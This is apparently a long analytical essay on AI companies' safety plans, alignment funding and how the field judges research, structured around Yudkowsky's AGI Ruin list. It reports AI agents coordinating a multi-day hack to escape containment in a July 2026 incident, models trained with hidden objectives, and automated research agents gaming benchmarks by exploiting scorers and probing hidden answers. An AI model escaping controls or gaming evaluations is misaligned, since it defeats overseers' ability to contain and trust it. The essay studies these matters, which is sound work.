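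One of the six areas, existential safety, has four indicators: the company's strategy, monitoring and control of its own models, technical safety research, and support for outside research. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies (Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) got an F. No company had scored above a D in either 2025 edition. Existential safety was again the industry's worst area, and the panel judged even the constructive attempts "entirely inadequate".

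The institute also campaigns. It organized the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. Endorsing that statement is one of the index's 37 indicators, although it counts towards the grade for information sharing, not existential safety. One of the seven graders, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A D+ is therefore the average opinion of a panel chosen by a worried organization, and only one of the four indicators behind it is about having a strategy. The institute's evidence sheets are more useful than its grades, because anyone can compare them with the documents.

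The Future of Life Institute's evidence sheet for winter 2025 covers eight companies. The institute found no explicit strategy from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind for ensuring that AGI is aligned or under control, but it did find research and planning that they regularly updated. These three companies have published plenty of material, but the other five have published very little. Meta and xAI had only begun to engage with the topic. Z.ai said in its survey response that it had no explicit strategy yet but was developing one, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had no public policy on existential risk.

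Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from April 2025, is the closest to a plan of the sources considered here. It covers systems roughly as good as the top 1% of skilled adults. It distinguishes four sources of severe harm: misuse by people, misalignment, honest mistakes, and structural risks that no single actor causes. It focuses on the first two. To defend against misalignment, it proposes both making the model itself safer and surrounding it with security measures.

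The team wants to connect these defences to decisions through a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough to deploy. The Future of Life Institute describes two kinds. In an "inability case", the developer argues that the model cannot do the harm. In a "control case", the developer argues that safeguards will catch the model if it misbehaves. A control case is useful even when the model's alignment is in doubt, so it partly addresses what happens if alignment fails.

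OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on security and sandboxing, which means running a model in an enclosed environment that limits what it can reach. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access, isolates them inside virtual machines, and cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models then try to break out or to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

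OpenAI adopted much of this after an incident in July 2026 involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says the incident showed why not to rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Both sides of the 2022 argument can cite this. Christiano expected people to learn from failures that don't kill anyone, and OpenAI did. But Yudkowsky wrote in #43 that in surviving worlds key people find the flaws in their own plans, and here an accident exposed the flaw first, even though the idea that an AI might escape its enclosure was not new.

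These documents give less guidance on what to do if alignment keeps failing. A company can hold back one model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and try again. It is much less clear what it would do if every attempt failed for several years while its rivals carried on. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) addresses this by describing optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic futures, depending on how tractable alignment proves to be. In the pessimistic one, Anthropic would gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe and warn the world, so that its institutions could stop dangerous systems from being built. This plan depends on those institutions having a plan of their own.

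By summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they could support slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute points out that all these offers came with heavy conditions. Several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on the same verifiable terms, and no company committed to going first. The proposals also did not define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide. A plan for the case where alignment fails would consist mostly of answers to those questions.

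### Remaining risk, and who is bound

On the fourth standard, the companies have published almost nothing. The winter 2025 sheet has a column for quantitative safety plans, which put numerical bounds on the risk that control or alignment fails, and the Future of Life Institute found none at the eight companies. Numbers do circulate informally. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, but this was his personal view of the future and doesn't measure how much his company's precautions lower the risk.

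The companies could reasonably reply that nobody knows how to calculate such a bound. Aircraft certification in the United States aims for about one occurrence in a billion flight hours for each kind of catastrophic failure, and engineers can get near such figures because they have tested parts and long accident records. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted in September 2026, that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. At the time, OpenAI was still writing the framework that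 would turn these practices into rules.

This is a good reason not to publish a precise figure, but a weaker reason to publish none at all. Even a very rough range would show outsiders whether a company was prepared to run a model with a 1% or a 20% chance of catastrophe, and they could then argue about whether that was acceptable. Expecting a rough figure is also close to what Yudkowsky meant by the bridge, since an engineer who could not say how much load a bridge would carry would not be allowed to open it, however honest they were about the difficulty of working it out.

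It is less clear whether the documents bind the companies that wrote them. OpenAI says it has paused internal training, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so its written requirements have had some effect. But it also says that safety decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override that group. The institute could not tell which body within Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally.

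The law has begun to provide some of what is missing. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a broken promise can now have legal consequences. However, developers write these frameworks themselves and can revise them, so a company may be able to change an inconvenient promise before breaking it.

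The companies' plans are weakest where success depends on other companies and on governments. "Plan A", published in 2026 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, addresses this dependence. (It is a different document from Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D*.) Plan A is a recommendation, unlike the group's earlier scenario *AI 2027*, which was a prediction. It assumes that the United States government has seen several alarming advances in AI and concluded that the situation is getting out of control, and it proposes a deal with China to slow development. Under the deal, if alignment research falls behind, the two governments can hold back AI progress until it catches up.

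Some readers objected that the plan assumes an American government that makes only good decisions, and that whoever controls the pace of AI could abuse that power. Others asked how the plan would change if AI progress slowed down without any deal. A written, public plan is supposed to attract this kind of criticism. The plan's more basic limitation is that it binds nobody. The AI Futures Project runs neither government, whereas OpenAI can at least decide what it trains.

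### Leaving the work to AI

A plan to have AI do much of the alignment research underlies many of these documents, and Yudkowsky's critics and opponents have debated it since 2022. OpenAI publicly adopted the idea that year. Yudkowsky called it OpenAI's plan when he challenged readers to write down their criticisms of it before he and Soares published theirs. He wanted to see whether anyone would spot the fatal problems without him.

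*Have we already lost?*, a blog post from April 2026, describes how this idea fitted into the safety community's aims in 2024. The author remembers a plan with three steps. The first was to buy time, mainly through voluntary promises by companies to pause if their models became dangerous enough. A less popular option was to win the AI race by so many months that the leader could use some of them for safety work. The second step was to build AI systems that were good at research but not too powerful, and to get useful work out of them. The methods for controlling these systems could be makeshift, because they only had to hold for models that made researchers two or three times as productive. The third step was to turn this AI labour into technical and political solutions.

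The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development in the near future, but that companies might accept conditional promises. It also assumed that human researchers had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment on their own. Finally, it assumed that fairly weak systems could do much of the useful work, and that people could specify the problems well enough to hand them over, even if AI was only really good at tasks whose answers are easy to check.

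According to the author, the community largely carried out this plan, investing heavily in Anthropic, tests of dangerous capabilities, and alignment methods that work on current models. Many of the political plans then failed, and some of the more ambitious technical research did not succeed, but makeshift alignment of existing models went a fair bit better than expected. The author answers no to the question in the title.

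One commenter objected that this was the plan of Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, not of the whole field. Lightcone, the organization that runs LessWrong, had worked hard to ensure that other plans could also go ahead. Either way, a substantial group had a plan by 2024 and acted on it, so "There's no plan" was not literally true. But the author had to reconstruct the plan two years later "as I understood it", which suggests that it was not a written plan in the sense of #42. People who disagreed about what the plan was could not easily have found its flaws together.

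The main argument for the plan is that AI would add research labour. In the first row of the previous section's table of invented numbers, the researchers had a 22% chance of success, which would rise to 38% if AI tripled their output. This benefit requires only a system that is good enough at research and safe enough to use, not an aligned superintelligence. That system can then help with the next one.

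The benefit shrinks if the same AI also speeds up the building of more powerful AI. If it triples the output of alignment researchers but halves the time they have left, the chance is 27%. If it cuts the time to a third, the chance is 22%, the same as without the extra labour. This is why the first step of the 2024 plan, buying time, mattered so much to the second. A company that automates both alignment and capabilities research without slowing down has adopted only part of the plan.

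The main objection is that the plan defers the problem. Its supporters say that AI will work out how to align a superintelligence, and the 2024 version was vaguest on this point. *Have we already lost?* argues that the third step got the least effort, and that many people simply hoped to "wing it".

A plan can work even if it defers the solution. A government that funds cancer research doesn't know what the cure will be, and its plan is to pay people who might find one. But it can trust the scientists without already having the cure, whereas someone who asks an AI system for alignment research needs to know that the system isn't misleading them, which is part of what the research was meant to establish. Supporters can answer that a little alignment is enough to start with, and that each system has to be trustworthy only for the work it does. That answer depends on there being a range of ability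 in which AI is strong enough to make progress that people can't, but too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky argues in #7 and #30 that no such range exists for pivotal acts, but that doesn't settle whether one exists for alignment research. Even if one does, people would have to be able to tell good AI-written research from bad.

In a statement reported in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI warns that as AI does more of the research, people may struggle to monitor or direct it and could lose practical control over how AI develops. It says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". In a separate policy statement, OpenAI promises to argue for international standards on when and how development should slow or stop. If governments agreed to them, such standards could provide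 the time that was meant to come from the companies' voluntary promises under the 2024 plan.

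## Does the alignment field reward the wrong work?

Any plan that relies on more alignment research, whether people or AI systems do it, assumes that somebody can tell which research is good. Yudkowsky doubts this in #38 to #41, where he makes four claims:

- Researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed (#38).
- Funders cannot tell this work from real progress (#38 and #40).
- Talented people from other fields mostly won't do great alignment work (#40).
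- Almost nobody can find the difficulties unless someone else points them out (#39 and #41).

The first two claims are about incentives and judgement, which a field could in principle improve, and the other two are about ability. If only a handful of people can do the work, better incentives will achieve little, because hardly anyone can respond to them.

### How papers come to stand in for progress

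The argument in #38 starts from the fact that nobody can directly observe progress towards a safe AGI, so employers and funders look at papers, citations and earlier grants instead. This is reasonable at first, since people who understand a problem usually have more to publish about it. But researchers then have to choose between a hard problem that may take five years and lead to nothing publishable, and an easier one nearby that will produce a paper in six months. Those who choose the easier problem get the jobs and grants, and later train students, review papers and advise funders, while the others leave or change topic. Even if everyone is honest, after a few rounds of this the field consists mostly of people who are good at finding publishable problems, and the number of papers is no longer a good guide to progress.

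Christiano accepts much of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he observes that researchers in other areas often pick problems because they are tractable or barely out of reach. The habit does little harm there, since a chemist who swaps an impossible problem for a possible one still adds to chemistry. People chose alignment because it was important, and Christiano notes that nobody has made sure the problem can be solved. He also blames low concern about the long-term future, which makes people less picky about what their research helps with.

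How much money goes to useful work depends on how well funders can recognize it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a tenth of proposed projects would really help. A funder that can't tell which ones will spend a tenth of its money on useful work. If it accepts 60% of the useful projects and 20% of the useless ones, the useful share rises to 25%. If applicants then learn what the funder likes, so that it accepts half of the useless projects, the share falls to about 12%. The share can also fall below a tenth, because useful projects may look worse than useless ones if they are slow and have no results to show. A funder that accepts 30% of the useful projects and 60% of the useless ones will spend only about 5% of its money on useful work.

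When Yudkowsky says the field has no "recognition function", he is describing the funder who does no better than chance. His remarks about incentives suggest the last case, in which the funder does worse than chance. But even then, a billion dollars would pay for $50 million of useful work, slightly more than the largest funder spent on the whole field in 2023. The money would be nearly worthless only if the useless work also did harm. Yudkowsky says it would drown out the little progress being made elsewhere, which could happen if the people who need the good work can't find it.

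### Is a research field like a trained system?

Yudkowsky expects the same kind of failure when engineers train an AI system on a proxy. Of his institutional items, #38 and the part of #40 about funders can be read as proxy failures with people in place of neural networks. #39 and #41 don't fit that reading, because they are claims that an ability is rare. #4 doesn't fit either, since two companies could both understand exactly what they want and still race because each expects the other to.

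Even in #38, the resemblance between a research field and an AI training process is limited. Training adjusts a system towards a score, often over a huge number of steps, and nothing in it depends on what the score was for. A research field selects people in a few rounds over years, and many of them joined because they cared about the original aim. They can notice that papers no longer reflect progress, complain about it, and take a pay cut to work on something else. Funders can also change their criteria. So it would be surprising if a field drifted as far from its purpose as a heavily optimized AI system could.

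The field is in a worse position in one respect, though, because it has few outside judges. Engineers who train a system can test it from outside and start again if they dislike the result. The people who review alignment papers and advise funders mostly come from the field itself, so they may have learned the same bad standards. In #40 Yudkowsky offers himself as the outside judge, but says he lacks the stamina to evaluate everything. If funders paid for work after it was done, as he prefers, the judges would know more, but they would still have to judge it before the first critical try, when their verdict might matter most.

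Even honest researchers with excellent incentives could produce much the same literature if alignment has no ground truth to check answers against.

### The billion dollars

The billion dollars in #38 was hypothetical in 2022. Between February and August that year, the FTX Future Fund granted roughly $32 million to AI safety, before it collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. Open Philanthropy, then probably the largest funder, spent about $46 million in 2023. Now called Coefficient Giving, it has greatly increased its spending, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field and training them).

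Two other sources cover funding more broadly. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* has a comment with estimates for each funder in 2024, and *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) covers eleven funders in 2025 and 2026. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the number of full-time-equivalent staff from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work.

| Measure | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
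|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, by its own count | | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| All funders, narrower count in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* | | $111 million | | |
| Eleven funders, sum of rows in *AI safety funder bulletin* | | | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion |
| Technical staff, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | 300 | | 600 | |
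| Policy, advocacy and other staff, same source | 100 | | 500 | |

These figures are rough. The narrower count for 2024 attributes only $63.6 million to Open Philanthropy, well under half of what the organization itself reports, presumably because the two define AI safety differently. The bulletin double-counts some money that one funder gives to another. The staff estimates may well be too low. One commenter noticed that past revisions had always raised them and guessed that the count was missing a third to a half of the people.

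Still, the money has clearly grown faster than the workforce. Coefficient Giving expects to commit about six times as much in 2026 as in 2024, while the number of technical staff doubled in three years. Yudkowsky's experiment is therefore under way, but about two thirds of Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2024 to 2026 fall in 2026, so most of the research they will pay for hasn't been done yet.

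Some of the new grants have little to do with #38. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years, and outsiders can check much of what it produces. Redwood Research, which works on AI control (keeping AI systems safe to use even if they are misaligned), is getting more than $70 million over two years. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

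The largest grant is a better test: Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution brings together researchers from the alignment team at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) and from Timaeus, a research group. It aims to find methods that justify higher confidence than today's. Reed (2026), in an interview with Irving, calls the projects in its portfolio neglected research bets. Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it will run small and medium-sized experiments without large training runs, and pay well above academic norms. A funder that cared only about quick papers would be unlikely to make this its largest grant. That counts against the incentive claim in #38, though it doesn't show that the grant is a good one.

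Governments have also begun to fund this research. UK AISI launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and total support had reached £27 million by the time it announced the first 60 grants.

### Can the funders judge?

The funders themselves think they are mainly short of people who can judge which work to fund. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post, Coefficient Giving expects each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If it hires one person fewer, that money usually sits in an account for another year. An organization that believed it couldn't recognize good work would have little reason to hire more grantmakers, since it could choose grants at random. Coefficient Giving says it has learned from a decade of watching what its grants did or didn't achieve, and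 from private information about the people it funds.

Coefficient Giving could be wrong about its own judgement. One commenter compared it with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. The commenter argued that Coefficient Giving should copy this method if it works, and that the other fund should stop using it if it doesn't. A member of Coefficient Giving's staff replied that some of the other fund's choices looked doubtful in light of specific information, and that creating new organizations takes far more time than answering applications. Another commenter thought that Coefficient Giving's past grant to OpenAI looked fairly terrible in hindsight. Experienced funders evidently disagree about particular grants, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

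Coefficient Giving is also spending less time on each decision. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. If time is short, this may be right, because a good project that waits a year for money could be too late. But it also helps applicants who have learned to make a proposal sound promising, which is how the useful share fell from 25% to 12% in the invented example.

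Since #40 implies that only Yudkowsky can reliably judge alignment work, the quality of his judgement is part of the evidence. It matters more because he names no project in #38 that funders wrongly favoured or overlooked. Christiano doubts that Yudkowsky's picture of research is based on the history of science, knowledge of how healthy academic disciplines work, or research experience. Christiano also cites predictions that Yudkowsky got wrong, such as his bet that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson and his view that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry.

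Two failed predictions are weak evidence. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* adds to it, finding that four years of progress had fit Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's. For instance, Christiano expected developers to train AI on many small tasks with quick feedback and combine the resulting abilities in large projects. A commenter replied that the gap between the two men was not huge, and that Christiano had lost a bet about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This evidence doesn't show that Christiano could pick better grants, but it makes it hard to treat a funder's disagreement with Yudkowsky as a sign that the funder cannot judge alignment work.

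### What happened to the research programmes

The second part of *Have we already lost?*, "Reasons for Doom", is gloomy about the more ambitious research. In 2024 many researchers still had high hopes for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. ARC was working on its problem of eliciting latent knowledge and on "heuristic arguments", a related attempt to reason formally about what a network does. Others were applying singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn, or trying to build AI scientists that would answer questions without acting as agents. All of this work was still going on in April 2026, but the author judged that none of it had been a massive success.

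*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists the technical research groups at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute as having closed in 2024. MIRI had spent years on problems that Yudkowsky considered central, but the analysis lists it as an advocacy organization.

This record fits #38 less well than it seems to. A fair number of people took on hard problems, with funding, and have so far not succeeded. That is some evidence that the problems are hard or the approaches were wrong, but poor evidence that everybody chose easy problems.

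In the third part of *Have we already lost?*, "Reasons for Optimism", the same author argues that the more modest work did better, with empirical, improvised methods continuing to work on more capable models than some people had expected. Models increasingly noticed when they were being tested, but many test results still plausibly reflected their real behaviour. They were bad at acting covertly with minimal prompting. The written reasoning of at least OpenAI's models was fairly honest and useful for monitoring, and nobody had seen models deliberately sabotage work inside the companies. Most of the safety teams and government institutes that existed in 2024 had also survived, and many had grown.

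The Hugging Face incident came three months later. Coefficient Giving describes it as a multi-day hack coordinated by OpenAI's agents, so the optimistic account now needs a large qualification. A commenter had already objected that the good record was also consistent with forecasts in which models start scheming only once they are more capable. Yudkowsky's #13, on problems that weaker systems don't show, supports the same objection. Improvised methods that work on today's models are useful either way, because they let people get safer work out of those models, but the field disagrees about whether they are also progress on the lethal problem.

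One commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, for example, said that AI systems had produced stronger published results in safety research than in capabilities research. The commenter cited an automated search that found state-of-the-art attacks on language models, and an automated researcher working on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Someone replied that these were not central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence. Neither side disputed the results. A field that was good at recognizing valuable work would probably have an agreed way to settle how much they mattered, so Yudkowsky looks largely right on this point.

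### The pull of Anthropic

"Reasons for Doom" also claims that Anthropic employs so much of the world's AI safety talent that the safety community no longer really has an independent existence outside the company. Its author thinks that Anthropic had a plurality of this talent, weighted by skill, in 2024 and clearly had a majority by 2026.

This is hard to reconcile with the available headcount. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* assigns Anthropic only 40 of 604 active technical staff. On those numbers, the average safety researcher at Anthropic would have to count for more than fourteen elsewhere for Anthropic to make up a majority. More likely, the headcount for Anthropic is far too low. The analysis includes only teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability and describes its company figures as possible underestimates. Commenters on "Reasons for Doom" also called the claim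 about the community an exaggeration. One thought it was false for governance, forecasting and public opinion but quite plausible for technical work.

If the claim is roughly right about technical work, the proxy has changed since 2022. A researcher inside a company may care less about citations and more about whether a method helps with the next model. That is an improvement in some ways. As one commenter pointed out, most of the interesting or worrying behaviours don't occur in small models, so people without access to a large one are at a serious disadvantage. But usefulness for the next model is also a proxy, and it favours work on problems that the next model already has.

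The author does not think the concentration is necessarily bad. Some plans for AI safety depend on Anthropic leading the field, which requires good researchers there. The concentration becomes bad if Anthropic is wrong about key questions, reasons in ways that suit its profits or status, or can't make good use of more people. Outsiders would struggle to notice any of this. Companies publish some of their results late or not at all, so an independent researcher can spend months rediscovering something a company already knows. Coefficient Giving is now pushing in the other direction with Project Tailwind, which looks for people, particularly staff at the leading AI companies, to found ambitious new safety organizations.

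### Can outsiders learn to do it?

The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is now making a prominent attempt to bring in talent from another field. He won a Fields Medal in 2026 for work that included helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that he then joined OpenAI to work on AI safety, which he called the most important issue of our time. Twelve days after first talking with him, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for an institute he is setting up. According to The Logic, the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with researchers who build the most advanced models.

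It is too early to expect results, and Yudkowsky could reasonably say that this is not quite what he had in mind. If all 30 places fill, the initial grant comes to about $330,000 per professor, far short of $5 million each. Tsimerman also seems to have come because he was worried, and Yudkowsky concedes in #40 that highly talented people who are genuinely interested and have done the reading have a better chance than a random person.

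Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, is an earlier case. He gave up a tenured academic post to apply singular learning theory to alignment. The move clearly succeeded in that he helped start a new line of research and attracted colleagues to it. People disagree about whether it has produced great alignment work. Singular learning theory is on the April 2026 list of programmes without a massive payoff, but Coefficient Giving's largest safety grant now helps fund it. Yudkowsky describes this difficulty in judging alignment work in #40. Mathematicians can't yet check Tsimerman's contributions to alignment the way they can check his proof.

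### Finding the difficulties unprompted

In a comment on the original post, Evan Hubinger called Yudkowsky's complaint in #41 that nobody else had written the list ridiculously unfair. He said any overview is a personal selection, so naturally nobody had made the same one. He was confident that he, Christiano, Richard Ngo or the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant had already written about every core technical idea in the list. He matched most of items #1 to #36 to earlier documents and called a few mere replies to particular bad plans. He then chose three items more or less at random and quoted the earlier passages. Another commenter mostly accepted two of these matches but thought the third missed Yudkowsky's point.

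Yudkowsky challenged Hubinger to name difficulties that the list had left out. Hubinger named some, arguing for instance that even with perfect tools for looking inside a model, nobody could establish that it was safe without access to its training process. Yudkowsky urged him to expand his answer into a full post, but added that the list was meant to cover more central difficulties. Yudkowsky also qualified his claim in #39 to have worked everything out from "the null string", or no input at all. He acknowledged that writers such as Hans Moravec, Eric Drexler and Vernor Vinge had alerted him to the importance of the subject.

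In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, one respondent said that every research field contradicts the idea that progress requires people to come up with all the arguments themselves. Physicists learn quantum mechanics from teachers and textbooks, and some later discover things their teachers did not know. Another respondent said they could have written the arguments they agreed with, and often had.

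A better version of Yudkowsky's point gives a field good reason to value people who find new flaws. If the first fatal mistake leaves nobody to learn from it, somebody has to notice it in advance, and people who see problems only after others explain them can't do that. But a field needs only some people who can, and they don't all have to find the same flaws.

The test in #41 wouldn't identify those people very well. A researcher who agreed with Christiano that several of the 43 items were wrong would have written a different list, however good they were at noticing danger. And now that Yudkowsky has published his list, anyone can reproduce it from memory, so a funder who used the test today would mostly reward people for having read him.

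## Would better feedback let the field judge its own work?

Yudkowsky's complaint that the alignment field cannot recognize progress may simply follow from his claims about AI, though it sounds like a criticism of researchers and funders. If nothing shows whether a piece of alignment work has succeeded, even honest and well-funded people will fail to recognize good work. On this reductive thesis, #38 is a technical claim rather than an institutional one.

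Two technical items in the copy of the list on MIRI's website support the thesis. In #18, Yudkowsky argues that alignment has no reliable ground truth, meaning a correct answer for checking what a system does. Human ratings don't provide one, because a system can earn a high rating either by doing what people want or by deceiving its raters. In #13, he argues that many problems of superintelligence won't appear in systems that are still safe to run. His example is a system that behaves better on the surface to fool its programmers. With no other information, one might guess that this problem appears about midway through the sequence of problems. About half of them would then first appear after it, when good behaviour is no longer good evidence.

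In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano responds to #13 by arguing that people can study this kind of deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they die regardless of what other problems come later, and if they solve it, they can go on to study the others. He concludes that the order in which the problems appear doesn't much affect the overall chance of success. The argument holds only if people can tell whether they have solved deception. A laboratory that wrongly thought it had would look for the remaining problems in a system that was hiding them.

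### Feedback and incentives can come apart

A missing ground truth is only one possible reason a field might judge its work poorly. The truth may come out too late to help. Funders and employers may reward whatever they can measure. Researchers may agree on a result but have no shared standard for what it shows. If the reductive thesis is right, these other causes matter little, and a field with good feedback should judge its work well even when its incentives are bad.

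Psychology is a counterexample. Psychologists can usually find out whether a result is real by repeating the experiment, but for decades few did, because journals preferred new and positive findings and hardly anyone had a career reason to check old ones. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, published its attempts to repeat 100 studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats found one.

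The opposite case is good incentives without feedback. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute use the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves were supposed to travel. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in it without good evidence, and abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. They had lacked a sensitive enough test, which explains the mistake without assuming that they were chasing easy publications.

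| | Good incentives | Bad incentives |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedback available** | Physics after 1887, on the aether | Psychology before 2015 |
| **Little or no feedback** | Physics before 1887, on the aether | Alignment, as Yudkowsky describes it |

If the table is right, alignment would need both better incentives and better feedback. With only better incentives it would be in the position of the early aether physicists, and with only better feedback, in that of psychology. The aether case also shows that feedback may have to be created, since Michelson had to build an instrument and somebody had to pay for it. A field can therefore lack feedback because its question can't be answered yet or because nobody has made the effort to answer it, and only the first reason is a fact about AI.

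### Where researchers can now check their work

One way to get a ground truth is to build a known flaw into a model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to pursue a secret goal and challenged four teams to find it. The goal was to exploit flaws in the automated scorers that companies use in training, by doing whatever the model predicted would score highly. Three teams found it by searching the training data, testing the model's behaviour and using tools to look inside the network. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

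This auditing game shows clearly whether the auditors succeeded, which is what Yudkowsky said the field lacked. It also shows that access matters, though four teams are too few to show how much. But the researchers chose the goal themselves and taught it to the model partly through written documents, which an auditor could find. A goal that arose by accident might leave no such trace, and a much more capable model might hide its goal.

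Anthropic has also turned one part of alignment research into a problem with a numerical score. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for people who supervise an AI smarter than they are. Researchers measure how much of the gap between the two models the student closes:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the score is 0.75, because the student has gained 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling.

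In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four existing methods by hand on a test of predicting which of two chat replies people prefer. Their best score was 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

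The agents also looked for ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On programming questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had tried to make the tests resistant to tricks but had predicted none of these. They caught and disqualified such entries. As in the psychology case, though on a smaller scale, there was plenty of feedback and a strong incentive to misuse it.

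Other tests gave weaker results than the 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, neither of which the agents had worked on while developing it. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, it gave no statistically significant improvement. They suspect this was partly because their trial was simple.

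The score also has a limit that better methods won't remove. Researchers can calculate the ceiling only because they already have the correct answers, which they would not have for work that no human can check. The student model also had no reason to mislead its teacher, so the score measures how well a method can draw out a cooperative model's abilities using flawed instruction. It does not measure whether the method would work on a system that was trying to deceive people, which is the difficulty in #18.

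Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution would let them train AI researchers to judge less clear-cut work. But Bowkis and his colleagues argue that without a way to evaluate performance on the real task, nobody can directly measure whether skill at the practice task has carried over to it.

### Ten measurable failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) studied behaviour closer to that of real products. It covered ten failures, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). For each failure, a team of AI agents tried to improve a small model on three to five benchmarks at once. If a method brought no gain on one benchmark, it scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark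 hidden.

The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a stated goal) of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. This is useful to a field that has to use proxies, because several different proxies are harder to satisfy than one without a real change in behaviour.

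The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures that the ideas covered. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, since the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. But for three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero. The benchmarks quickly showed that these plausible methods from experienced people did not work, whereas a funder in 2022 would probably have had to judge such proposals by how they read.

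Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of it was resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method, though the researchers warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

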